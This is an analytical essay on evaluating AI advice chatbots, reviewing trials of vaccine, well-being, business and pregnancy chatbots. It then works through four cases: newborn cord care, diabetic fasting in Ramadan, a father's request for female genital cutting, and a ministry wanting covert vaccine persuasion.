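*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,671 parents of girls in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui province. Parents there pay for the vaccine themselves, at $48 a dose for a Chinese version and $183 for the imported one most of them want. The researchers randomly chose half the classes and gave parents in them two weeks' access to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which drew its answers from a database that public health experts had checked. The other parents got only the usual local promotion of the vaccine.

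| After two weeks | Chatbot | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the chatbot | 81% | Not offered |
| Average knowledge score, out of 10 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| Consulted a health professional about the vaccine | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate their daughter | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Booked or received the vaccine | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Received the vaccine | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The small difference in willingness could be due to chance, and it existed before the trial. So the chatbot led more parents to act without making more of them favour the vaccine. More than 70% had been willing at the start, and many of their questions were about practical matters such as eligibility, price and where to book. A researcher who measured only attitudes would have concluded that the chatbot had failed.

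In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues recruited 1,297 parents online in the United States, Canada and Britain and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got no message. The other three spent at least three minutes either reading official health leaflets, talking to GPT-4o in its usual style, or talking to it in a chattier style. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating.

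Immediately afterwards, all three groups that got a message were more inclined to vaccinate than parents who got none. The effect size was 0.53 for the leaflets, 0.48 for the usual chatbot and 0.33 for the chatty one. By 45 days, only the leaflets still had a detectable effect (0.17). None of the three groups reported more vaccinations than the parents who got no message.

The different comparison groups explain part of the contrast. Hou and colleagues compared the chatbot with usual care, so they could not show whether a good leaflet would have done as well. Their chatbot group also got a reminder with the link every four days, and the reminders alone may have prompted some bookings. Sehgal and colleagues compared the chatbot with a strong alternative, perhaps an unrealistically strong one, because few parents at home would spend three minutes on a leaflet.

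Duration also matters, but less than it first appears. The Chinese parents had two weeks, but their typical session lasted 2.9 minutes, about as long as the conversations in the other trial. They could choose when to ask questions and come back after talking to a spouse or a doctor, which a parent completing a paid survey had little reason to do.

The trials also counted different outcomes. Most of the successes in the Chinese trial were bookings, which parents reported themselves, while Sehgal and colleagues counted only vaccinations. Their trial was also too small to rule out a useful effect. At 45 days, about 220 parents remained in each group and roughly 9% said their child had been vaccinated, so the trial had at best an even chance of detecting a rise as large as the 5.3 percentage points in China.

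The difference between the two groups of parents may matter most. Most of the Chinese parents were willing to vaccinate but had not done so. Parents in the other trial began with an average likelihood of vaccinating of 27 out of 100, so the chatbot had to change their minds before it could help them book. This suggests that a chatbot is better at helping people do what they already favour than at changing their minds, though comparing two trials in different countries cannot prove that.

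### How many people for one more vaccination

A ratio can make a small benefit sound large. Hou and colleagues report that parents with the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to book or vaccinate, after statistical adjustment. It is often more useful to ask how many people a service must reach for one more of them to get the result:

people per extra outcome = 1 / (share with the advisor − share without it)

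With the chatbot, 92 of 1,294 parents booked a vaccination or had their daughter vaccinated, compared with 25 of 1,377 without it. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, so the service had to reach about 19 parents for each extra booking or vaccination. The researchers checked vaccinations received within the trial against official records, and there were 17 with the chatbot and 1 without it. That difference is 1.24 percentage points, so the service had to reach about 80 parents for each extra girl vaccinated.

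Neither figure is wrong. The imported vaccine was so scarce that families often waited six months or more, so a two-week trial would miss most of the vaccinations it caused. If half the bookings in each group led to a vaccination, the figure would be about 31. The estimate of 80 is also imprecise because it rests on 18 girls. A rough margin of error is about 50 to 170, and it would be wider after allowing for similarities between parents in the same class.

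People who drop out can also change a trial's result. About a fifth of the parents who joined the trial in China were missing from the final count. If none of them booked, the figure of 19 becomes 23. The change is modest because both groups lost about the same share. The losses were uneven in the other trial, where 72 parents in the two chatbot groups opened the survey but never finished the conversation and the question after it, compared with 20 in the other two groups.

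An operator can multiply the number by the cost of reaching one person and compare the total with the cost of other approaches. Hou and colleagues suspect that the vaccine's price and short supply kept many parents who had consulted a doctor from getting their children vaccinated. If so, a subsidy might produce more vaccinations than a better chatbot.

### Advice that people follow without benefit

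Researchers evaluating an HPV vaccination programme can just count the girls who get vaccinated, because other studies have already shown that the vaccine prevents cancer. Most personal advice has no such evidence behind it, so researchers also have to measure whether following it helps.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the study, 2,302 people, representative of the British population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies or interests. The chatbot made suggestions to both groups. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. People followed advice on serious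 matters nearly as readily as on trivial ones.

People who discussed a problem followed much of the advice they received, but this did not leave them happier than people who talked about hobbies. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, but by the follow-up the difference had gone and both groups were roughly back where they had started. Luettgau and colleagues also looked for individuals whose depression or anxiety had become clearly worse, since an average can hide them. These people made up about 6 to 8% of every group, so the advice did not seem to be the cause.

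A survey of satisfied users can't show on its own that advice worked. In the trial, people who followed the advice reported a larger rise in well-being than people who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. People who act on suggestions may simply be readier to change, or more inclined to report good news.

A well-being questionnaire may miss some of the benefits of AI advice, especially advice about health. Someone who took a suspicious mole to a doctor may have gained years of life without feeling any happier three weeks later. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, involved only one conversation per person, and filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them. It is good evidence that people's willingness to follow advice does not establish the advice's value, but it does not show that AI advice is useless.

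A product built for well-being may do better than a general chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app for students. The trial counted everyone who was offered the app, however little they used it. Feelings such as calm held up better among students offered the app than in the control group, and their sense of belonging grew while the control group's stayed flat. The benefit seems to have been mainly more positive feelings rather than less depression or anxiety.

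Sometimes researchers can measure a change in behaviour but not say whether it was good. In the Chinese hospital trial, prescriptions fell, tests rose and total spending did not change. Patients with the chatbot were slightly less likely to return within two weeks (1.2 percentage points), perhaps because they were healthier or had gone elsewhere. They were also less satisfied with the visit. In the following months the extra testing continued, at 1.6 percentage points, while the fall in prescribing faded. Chen and colleagues decline to say whether patients were better off overall, because some of the avoided medicines may have been necessary and some of the added tests wasteful. They are right to be cautious, and an operator can avoid the same difficulty by deciding before the trial which changes would count as improvements.

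### When the average hides the losers

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave a random half of 640 Kenyan small-business owners an AI assistant on WhatsApp. The assistant ran on GPT-4 and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other owners got standard business guides, which almost nobody used. The researchers then asked about sales and profits four times over two months.

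On average the assistant made no detectable difference, but the researchers had planned beforehand to analyse firms that had been doing well and firms that had been doing badly separately. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant made the weaker firms do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15% better. The working paper had put the weaker firms' loss at 8%. The researchers compared each group with similar firms that had no assistant, so the result cannot be explained by weak firms often recovering by themselves and strong ones slipping back.

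Owners of weak and strong firms asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, but they used different ones. Owners of weak firms tended to pick generic advice, such as cutting prices and advertising more, which lowers income and raises costs if it doesn't bring in enough customers. Owners of strong firms found advice that suited their business, such as a way to get power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting through the Noise* suggests another possibility, that the assistant was too reluctant to tell owners of failing firms to close. Nobody has tested this, but it is compatible with both groups getting similar advice, since owners of failing firms may have needed something different.

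Even if the average result had been favourable, poorer users could still have lost income. Suppose a weak firm earns $50 a month and a strong one $300. If the first loses 10% and the second gains 15%, their combined income rises by $40, but the poorer owner has $5 less. An operator trying to reduce poverty should count that as a failure for half its users.

### A pregnancy service that outgrew its trial

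The Kenyan charity Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. The service is one of the closest real examples to the chatbot in Lahore. It sends advice and appointment reminders, and when women text back with questions, software answers the routine ones and passes urgent ones to staff.

Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, tested the platform with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities. Facilities chosen at random invited women to join, and the others did not. Women at the facilities that sent invitations knew slightly more, prepared slightly better for the birth and got slightly more routine care. The effect sizes ran from 0.06 to 0.09, less than half of what researchers usually call small. Seeking care for danger signs such as bleeding is perhaps the behaviour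 most likely to save a life, and the trial found no clear effect on it. The trial relied on what women said over the phone and was too small to detect an effect on illness or death.

A small effect can still be worthwhile when a service is cheap and reaches hundreds of thousands of women, but promotional figures make the effect sound much larger. AI4D, an AI-for-development programme, credits PROMPTS with raising attendance at prenatal check-ups by 20% and doubling the use of family planning after birth. Those figures may come from other studies or from the service's own records, so an operator should ask what each was compared with before relying on it.

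The service has also changed since the trial collected its data in 2021 and 2022. According to MIT Solve, which supports social ventures, PROMPTS now runs on a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, and operates in four countries. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that it gets 15,000 questions a day and flags about 7% as potentially urgent. That is roughly 1,050 a day for a team of 18 nurses, who also audit the automatic replies. Lisa Mushega, a policy expert at a coalition of health care providers that includes Jacaranda, told NPR that women had used the service to recognise signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that it had sent a mother to a clinic with her jaundiced newborn. Her stories suggest the service can help, but they do not show how often it misses such cases.

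In an NPR interview, a researcher asked who would notice if the system treated an urgent message as routine. Nurses could check by reading a random sample of the messages labelled routine. If they read 300 and found no missed emergencies, the true rate could still be 1%, or about 140 women a day. They would have to read 3,000 and find none to lower that upper limit to 14 women a day. Jacaranda's nurses do audit answers, and the number of "routine" messages they check is probably the most important safety figure for a service of this kind.

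### Which models the trials tested

| Trial | Model | Compared with | Followed for | Final measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hou and colleagues | GPT-4 with a checked database | Usual care | Two weeks | Bookings (reported), vaccinations (records) |
| Sehgal and colleagues | GPT-4o | Official leaflets, or nothing | 45 days | Vaccinations (reported) |
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | A chat about hobbies | Two to three weeks | Well-being questionnaires |
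| Otis and colleagues | GPT-4 | Business guides | Two months | Sales and profits (reported) |
| Vatsa and colleagues | Software that sorted messages | Facilities that did not offer the service | Seven to eight weeks after birth | Knowledge and care (reported) |

All of these systems are older than the ones people use now, and any trial that follows people for a year will always have tested an old model by the time it ends. Better models should help at some steps more than others. A current model might ask a struggling shopkeeper about her costs before suggesting a price cut, but it would not make a $183 vaccine cheaper or put it back in stock.

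Most newer trials concentrate on the earlier steps. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew personal details about them. The last questionnaire came straight after the fifth conversation, so the study cannot show what happened to their relationships. Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments with Gemini 3 Pro measured preferences and immediate choices.

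*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran in Google's health app in the United States from November 2025 to May 2026. It compared a chatbot given only minimal instructions with agents designed to prepare patients for an appointment. The comparison is useful because so many people can now consult a general chatbot anyway. It can show whether the special design adds any benefit, but not whether patients are better off with AI than without it.

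Trials that measure final outcomes take longer and are more easily cut short. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes a plan to recruit 875 pairs of parents and adolescents and count actual HPV vaccinations over 16 months. The trial would also have shown whether giving adolescents access helped, since the Chinese trial dealt only with parents. The US National Institutes of Health ended the grant five months in, when the researchers had recruited 50 pairs and 21 of those had completed the questionnaires. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* describes a trial under way in Tanzania that gives women business owners AI advice by phone. This trial should help show whether the Kenyan result was typical.

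### What to measure, and against what

The charity in Lahore wants fewer babies to get botulism, but the disease is too rare to measure. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a trial needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

people per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average share of people with the outcome across the two groups, and d is the difference the trial should be able to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in 100,000 babies would get botulism without the chatbot, and that the chatbot would halve that rate. The trial would need about 2.4 million babies in each group. If the charity instead counts families who still give honey after a month, and expects the chatbot to cut that share from 60% to 50%, it needs about 400 families in each group.

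Measuring honey use is reasonable because doctors know that honey can carry the spores. But the substitute may be more dangerous, as it probably was for many families in Bangladesh, so the charity should also ask what the baby gets instead and count fevers, diarrhoea and hospital visits for any cause. It should ask the mother whether she is glad she used the service and whether it caused trouble at home. If her mother-in-law could see her answers on a shared phone, a researcher should ask in person at the clinic.

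Records are more reliable than recollections where they exist. Hou and colleagues used them to check vaccinations, and *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) describes a trial in Beijing student dormitories that used electricity meters and hot-water bills to measure the effect of AI messages. Nobody records whether a baby is given honey, so the charity could ask the grandmother separately what she gives the baby, and treat a large gap between the two answers as a sign that one person is saying what the interviewer hopes to hear.

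The charity should compare its chatbot with whatever families would otherwise have. In Lahore that might be a nurse's leaflet, a general chatbot or the grandmother's advice alone. If the charity compares the chatbot only with nothing, it may pay for one that works no better than a printed card. It should assign whole clinics, rather than individual mothers, to the chatbot or the comparison, because mothers in the same waiting room will share what they learn. Since withholding a promising service from half the mothers can seem unfair, the charity can offer it to them after the trial, as Hou and colleagues did.

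Follow-up has to last long enough for the advice to work, fade or do harm. For advice against giving babies honey, that means until the baby's first birthday, with an early check at about a month to catch dangerous substitutes. Two weeks is too short for vaccines that take half a year to arrive. For business advice, a couple of months may be enough to show how a price cut affects sales, but not whether the firm survives.

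The charity should choose in advance a few groups to examine separately, starting with those who have the least room to act on advice or recover from a mistake. In this case they might be mothers who live with their in-laws, mothers who cannot read easily and families without safe water. The list should be short because testing ten groups at the usual 5% significance level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. A trial also needs about four times as many people to detect a difference in effect between two halves of the users as it would to detect an overall effect of the same size.

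Finally, the charity has to know which version it tested. The playbook recommends freezing the product during a trial, or allowing only a few labelled versions, and withholding it from some people for comparison. A new model, a new language or a new kind of user may justify another trial. Until then, the charity can test each change on a random share of users and track the measures that the first trial showed were important.

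### Results that should stop a deployment

Under the playbook, a service needs a pass mark before launch and at least one early warning of harm afterwards. The charity in Lahore could adopt the stopping rules below before launch, while no jobs or donations depend on the service. Another service would need different rules.

| Result | What the charity does |
| --- | --- |
| A baby comes to serious harm and the advice probably contributed | Withdraws that advice the same day, and restores it only after finding and fixing the cause |
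| Nurses find more than 1 missed emergency in 1,000 messages labelled routine | Sends every message about symptoms to a nurse until the rate falls |
| Illness from all causes is probably higher with the chatbot, overall or in a group chosen in advance | Stops for those users, even if fewer families give honey |
| Mothers report more threats or violence at home than the comparison group | Stops advising them to confront relatives, and brings in local support staff |
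| After a year, families do no better than with the leaflet | Stops expanding, and uses the leaflet unless the chatbot is cheaper |

The standard of proof should depend on which mistake is worse. Scientists usually want strong evidence before they announce a benefit, but a parent would not want the charity to wait for equally strong evidence that the chatbot was making babies ill. The third row therefore uses a lower standard, "probably", which the charity should turn into a number before launch, such as an 80% chance of harm.

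A low threshold for raising an alarm produces false alarms, especially if somebody checks the results every week. Even at the usual 5% significance level, ten checks of accumulating results give roughly a 19% chance of at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. The charity can reduce this risk by making the main comparisons only on a few dates set in advance, while still investigating every serious incident immediately. Someone outside the team should see the figures first and have the authority to order a pause.

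Stopping a service can also do harm. If PROMPTS shut down without warning, a woman who started bleeding at two in the morning might text for help and get no reply. An operator whose users rely on the service in emergencies should keep the line to a nurse open when it switches off the automatic advice, and tell users what has changed.

The Kenyan result would justify withdrawing only part of the service. If the operator withdrew the assistant from everyone, stronger firms would probably lose a benefit, but offering it only to them would widen the gap between rich and poor owners. For weaker firms, the operator could suspend general suggestions, such as cutting prices, and test a version that first asks about costs and customers. If that version still left these owners poorer than similar owners without it, they should get a different kind of help.

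## Four requests worked through

The designer's questions are rarely equally hard to answer. When a new mother asks about her baby's navel, the hard part is the medical evidence, which differs from place to place. A man with diabetes who plans to fast has usually made up his mind and wants help. The advisor has to refuse a father who asks for a doctor to circumcise his daughter. The last request comes from a health ministry, and the developer has to answer it.

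### Ghee on the umbilical stump

Two days after giving birth at home in a village near Multan, Pakistan, a woman types "can i put ghee on navel". *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an Indian service whose users typically send questions like this, which are short, lack context and often mix languages. The system answers risky questions with replies that experts wrote in advance. Her question could be risky because she hasn't said whether the umbilical stump already looks infected.

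A newborn's umbilical stump is dead tissue where bacteria grow easily and can pass into the baby's blood. WHO (2022) recommends keeping the stump clean and dry. It also recommends applying chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, every day for the first week, but only in places where people commonly put harmful substances such as animal dung on the cord.

That condition comes from five large trials in Asia and Africa. According to WHO, chlorhexidine reduced the odds of death by 37% among babies whose families used substances such as dung, mud or dust. If 30 in every 1,000 of these babies would otherwise die, that is about 11 fewer deaths. Among the other babies the reduction was 11% and could be due to chance. The effect therefore depends heavily on the setting. *Efficacy of umbilical cord cleansing* lists a Pakistani trial with 22.8 deaths per 1,000 newborns with chlorhexidine and 36.1 without. *Components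 of clean delivery kits and newborn mortality* reports that in Zambia chlorhexidine saved no more babies than dry care.

*Efficacy of umbilical cord cleansing with a single application of 4% chlorhexidine* shows that stump infections in the same Pakistani trial fell from 75.9 to 31.7 per 1,000.

A model may also have learned an older rule that WHO has since retired. WHO (2014) recommended chlorhexidine for home births wherever at least 30 in every 1,000 newborns died, regardless of what families put on the cord.

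Families have reasons for using ghee. Coffey and Brown (2017), in *Umbilical cord-care practices in low- and middle-income countries*, reviewed 46 studies and found that people mostly want the stump to heal and fall off sooner. Some also want to keep out cold air or evil spirits. Chlorhexidine gives a grandmother something to apply, but Cochrane's *What are the benefits and risks of using antiseptics*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, estimates that it delays the stump's fall by nearly two days. A family that doesn't expect the delay may decide that the gel has failed and go back to ghee.

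The mother asked, and her baby is the one at risk, so the advisor owes her a direct answer. It shouldn't assume that she is the person who cares for the cord, or that she can buy the gel. A good reply might read:

"Please don't put ghee on the stump, because germs can get into his body there. Keep it clean and dry. Some clinics give a gel called chlorhexidine for the first week, so ask whether yours recommends it. The gel is only for the navel and can badly injure his eyes. The stump may fall off a day or two later than it would without the gel, which is normal. If the skin around the stump is red or swollen, or if he is hot or feeding badly, take him to a clinic now."

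Once she has answered, the chatbot can ask who usually looks after the cord and suggest giving that person the job of keeping it clean.

A reply that told her to keep her relatives' dirty remedies away from the baby and buy chlorhexidine today would be too forceful. It would insult the people she depends on, and might send her to buy a product that she cannot afford or that her clinic does not advise. At the other extreme, the chatbot could say that every culture has its own way of caring for the cord and that she should do what feels right. That would sound respectful but fail to answer her question, which does have an answer.

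An operator should expect modest results. In an Indian trial, *A mobile messaging service for families on postnatal knowledge and practices*, phone messages raised the rate of recommended cord care by 4.1 percentage points, from about 49%. Besides counting infections, the operator could usefully ask families what they put on the stump and for how many days. *Harmful newborn cord care practices and associated factors among mothers* quotes an Ethiopian mother who was told to use chlorhexidine until the stump separated but used it for two days.

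Informed people could still disagree about the chlorhexidine gel. WHO's examples of harmful substances are dirt, dust, clay, mud and dung, so it is unclear whether a village that uses only ghee qualifies. One doctor might recommend the gel to everyone in the district, since families may not admit to using dung and a tube costs well under a dollar. Another might object that the gel does little for babies whose cords are already clean, and that people have mistaken it for eye drops.

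### A taxi driver who intends to fast

A 58-year-old taxi driver in Birmingham has type 2 diabetes and takes insulin and gliclazide, a tablet that can cause low blood sugar. A month before Ramadan, he tells a chatbot that he will fast, as he does every year, and asks when to take his medicines. More than 150 million Muslims have diabetes, according to IDF's *14th DaR Conference presents updated Ramadan Guidelines and Risk Calculator* (2025), so an advisor with many users will get this question often.

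Fasting means no food, drink or oral medicine from dawn to sunset. His blood sugar could fall dangerously low in the afternoon and rise sharply after the evening meal. The International Diabetes Federation (IDF) and the Diabetes and Ramadan (DAR) International Alliance publish a calculator that adds up points for such things as previous low blood sugar, treatment and frailty. Afandi, Suliman and colleagues, in *The 2026 Update of the IDF-DAR Risk Calculator for Fasting*, pair each range of scores with medical and religious guidance:

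| Score | Medical opinion | Religious guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 3 (low risk) | Fasting is generally safe with a check-up and monitoring | Fasting is obligatory unless it proves a physical burden |
| 3.5 to 6 (moderate) | Safety is uncertain; he needs strict monitoring and careful changes to medicines | Fasting is preferable, but health concerns can excuse him after he consults a doctor |
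| Above 6 (high) | Fasting is unsafe, and doctors strongly advise against it | Islamic rulings support an exemption |

The score depends partly on preparation. Suppose the driver scores 6.5, including one point because nobody has taught him how to fast with diabetes. Taking a course would remove that point, and wearing a continuous glucose monitor would remove another half. His score would then be 5, and the religious guidance would change from support for an exemption to a preference for fasting. A chatbot, which has no authority to declare a religious duty, should therefore present the score as something to discuss with his clinic and, if he wishes, his imam.

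Specialists also dispute how well the calculator works. Writing for the Arab Diabetes Forum, a panel of doctors from Arab countries, Orabi, Elsherif and colleagues (2026) object in *Fasting safely during Ramadan with diabetes* that experts set the points by agreement instead of deriving them from patients' outcomes, and that the tool overestimates risk. In one study in the United Arab Emirates, it gave a higher score to a patient who came to serious harm than to one who didn't only about 61% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In a Malaysian study, the figure was 78%.

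Orabi and colleagues go further and state that fasting does not increase illness or death in people who manage their diabetes properly. This claim is harder to accept for this driver. The evidence is observational, and people who complete a fast may be healthier than those who give up. The same paper cites a large study, EPIDIAR, in which severe low blood sugar became more common during Ramadan, particularly among people on insulin or the type of tablet he takes. Newer drugs and better education may have reduced the danger since then, but he takes the older drugs.

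Whether to fast is still his decision. In *Diabetes and Ramadan*, Hassanein, Afandi and colleagues (2022) wrote the IDF-DAR guidelines partly for people who qualify for an exemption and fast anyway. According to *Ramadan Fasting and NCDs*, the American Diabetes Association avoided listing "indications" or "contraindications" for fasting in its 2005 advice because it regarded the choice as the patient's. But he drives for work, and if he faints at the wheel he may kill somebody else, so the advisor can press him harder about driving than about fasting.

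It could tell him:

"I can help you prepare. With insulin and gliclazide, fasting can make your blood sugar drop low enough for you to pass out, which is especially dangerous when you drive. It's important to see your diabetes team before Ramadan so they can work out your risk and change your doses. It isn't safe to change them yourself. You can also agree with the team on a reading at which you will end the fast. If you feel shaky, sweaty or confused, the safe thing to do is stop the car, take sugar and end the fast, even ten minutes before sunset. Have you had any low readings recently?"

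The detail about sunset matters because, in a study cited in *Can Mini-Dose Glucagon Prevent Fasting-Induced Hypoglycemia and Preserve Fasting?*, 75% of participants avoided breaking the fast close to the evening meal even when their blood sugar was low. A man who has decided beforehand what he will do has less to debate with himself at that moment. If his clinic rates him as high risk, the advisor should say plainly that doctors would advise him not to fast, and mention that he can take part in Ramadan by giving to charity.

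If a chatbot told him that diabetics must not fast and refused to discuss his medicines until he agreed, he would probably fast anyway. *Patient centred care in diabetology* warns that patients who are told not to fast may fast without telling their doctor. Wishing him a blessed Ramadan and reminding him to drink plenty of water before dawn would be friendlier but could be just as dangerous, because it wouldn't address his insulin.

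The operator should count episodes of severe low blood sugar, hospital visits and how many users saw a clinician first. The number who gave up fasting would be a poor measure of success, because some could have fasted safely. Doctors will still disagree about how firmly to discourage someone with a high risk score who has fasted for years without trouble. Some Muslims will also object to using a medical calculator to tell a low-risk patient that he is obliged to fast.

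### A father who wants a doctor to do it

A father in Cairo writes that his mother wants his nine-year-old daughter circumcised this summer. His sister bled badly when a traditional cutter did it, so he asks for the name of a good doctor.

WHO notes that parents often turn to health workers because they think this makes female genital mutilation less harmful. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Recommends Code to Outlaw Health Workers from Performing Female Genital Mutilation* reports that health workers have cut an estimated 52 million girls and women alive today, around a quarter of all those who have been cut. A doctor may use clean instruments and an anaesthetic, but the injury is still permanent, so the advisor should not help a parent find either a doctor or a traditional cutter.

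Refusing is only part of the job. The father's request doesn't show that he favours cutting. He may be looking for a compromise between his mother's wishes and his own fear, and that fear gives the advisor somewhere to begin. It can use his word for the procedure without endorsing it:

"I can't help you find someone to circumcise her. It would injure her permanently, even if a doctor did it. It is also illegal in Egypt. You saw what happened to your sister, and I can help you keep your daughter from going through it. Has your mother set a date? If the decision were only yours, what would you want?"

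If he doesn't want his daughter cut, he and the advisor can work out how to tell his mother. A doctor who opposes cutting might speak to her, an approach that has some support from a study described in WHO's *Engaging health workers to help end female genital mutilation* (2024). If he does want it, the advisor can ask what he fears would happen to an uncut daughter, and return to the danger of cutting without insulting him. When the date for the cutting is close, the advisor should give him the number of a local child-protection service early in the conversation.

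Calling him a child abuser and threatening to report him would be too forceful, and the threat would be dishonest if the service has no means of reporting anyone. He would probably close the chat and ask a cousin for a name. A one-line refusal would be too passive, even though it looks strict, because it doesn't tell him why the chatbot can't help and does nothing for the girl.

The operator will rarely learn what happened to her, but it can at least count how many parents keep talking after the refusal and how many accept an introduction to a clinician. It also has to decide before launch whether it will ever pass a child's details to the authorities, and tell users at the start what it decided. The British dispute over mandatory reporting applies here too.

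Suppose the father then asks whether the doctor could just make a small nick. In 2010 the American Academy of Pediatrics suggested that the law might allow doctors to offer a ritual nick, which removes no tissue, so that families would not take girls abroad for something worse. It withdrew the statement about a month later, after protests. People who still defend the idea point out that a nick does less damage than the circumcision of boys. Opponents reply that a nick still wounds a child for no medical reason and lends a doctor's authority to the custom. They add that nobody can check what happens in the clinic.

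Whether the offer of a nick does more good than harm depends largely on what families would otherwise do. Suppose doctors offered it to 100 families, 30 of whom would otherwise have had a daughter cut more severely and 70 of whom would have given up the idea. The offer would spare 30 girls a worse injury but injure 70 who would not have been cut at all. If the numbers were reversed, the offer would look much better. Nobody knows the real numbers, and under the stepping-stone model, a milder form could either hasten the end of a practice or entrench it.

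The advisor should answer the father truthfully. A nick does less damage than removing tissue, but WHO still counts it as female genital mutilation. The advisor should not suggest or arrange a nick, because it cannot tell whether his family would otherwise go ahead with cutting. Someone who puts harm reduction first could reasonably think that this refusal abandons the girls who will be cut anyway.

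### A ministry that wants to stay in the background

A health ministry asks a developer to build a free baby-care chatbot to raise measles vaccination rates. Parents would see a friendly name and a picture of a duck. The ministry wants the chatbot to steer conversations toward the vaccine without revealing this purpose, because it fears that suspicious parents would stay away.

Measles can kill, an unvaccinated child can infect others, and the vaccine prevents the disease. The ministry therefore has a strong medical case for recommending vaccination, but that doesn't entitle it to hide who is speaking. It also assumes that parents are suspicious, when many may live far from a clinic or have forgotten the date. Openness should do little to put those parents off, because they already want the vaccine and only need help getting it.

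For parents who do need persuading, the best evidence on how much disclosure weakens persuasion comes from politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no label and by 13.1 when a label told them they were talking to an AI. It rose by only 6.3 when a card also revealed the chatbot's aim and instructions. People who saw the card also thought worse of the campaign, although they were not noticeably angrier.

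The ministry might lose less than half of its effect. The card in the experiment also revealed that the chatbot had been told to hide its goal, which would make most people wary. An open service would have no such orders. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite research in which disclosure changed little when the intent to persuade was already obvious. Parents may expect a health ministry to favour vaccines. But participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, while a parent who dislikes the disclosure can leave at once.

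Concealment has a cost only if somebody finds out, which the experiment did not test. A rough calculation shows how likely discovery would have to be before concealment stopped paying. Suppose the chatbot reaches 100,000 parents and would get 4,000 more children vaccinated if it hid its aim, or 2,000 if it disclosed it. Suppose also that a scandal would lower vaccination by one percentage point among a million children, a loss of 10,000:

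break-even chance of discovery = (4,000 − 2,000) / 10,000 = 20%

If discovery is more likely than that, concealment leaves fewer children vaccinated on average. All these numbers are invented, but the secret could easily come out, because officials and contractors know it and the model's instructions contain it. Hiding an aim behind real vaccines is a much smaller deception than the sham vaccination drive in Pakistan, so it should do less damage.

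Even a well-kept secret would fail the disclosure check, because the ministry is hiding its aim precisely so that parents will not allow for it. The developer should offer to build an open service instead, with an opening such as:

"The Ministry of Health runs this service. It recommends the measles vaccine and wants more children to have it. I can help you find a clinic, explain the vaccine's risks and benefits, or answer other questions about your baby."

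The chatbot can then raise vaccination when a child is due, and still help with a fever if the parent declines the vaccine. It should state the ministry's role again when it brings up the vaccine, since the parent may have skipped the opening message months earlier.

The developer would be too passive if it built what the ministry asked for and added a label saying "AI". The label might satisfy European law, which has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2026, but in the experiment it made no meaningful difference to persuasion, and nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. The developer would be too forceful if it refused any project that favours vaccination, or insisted that every parent first see pages of instructions and a warning that the government wants to influence them. Parents would lose a useful service, and some would take the warning to mean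 that the vaccine was dangerous.

During a measles outbreak, an official might still argue that adults' interest in knowing the chatbot's aim matters less than the lives of children who had no say. Answering that argument takes evidence as well as principles, so the ministry could first try measures that need no concealment, such as reminders or evening clinics, and see how many children remain unvaccinated. Others would say the ministry's logo is enough disclosure because the ministry's purpose is obvious. The developer can test that by asking a sample of parents, after they have used the service, who runs it and what that organisation wants them to do.

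The ministry can also test two honest openings, one brief and one more detailed. It should compare how many children get vaccinated and whether parents who refused the vaccine come back when their child is ill.
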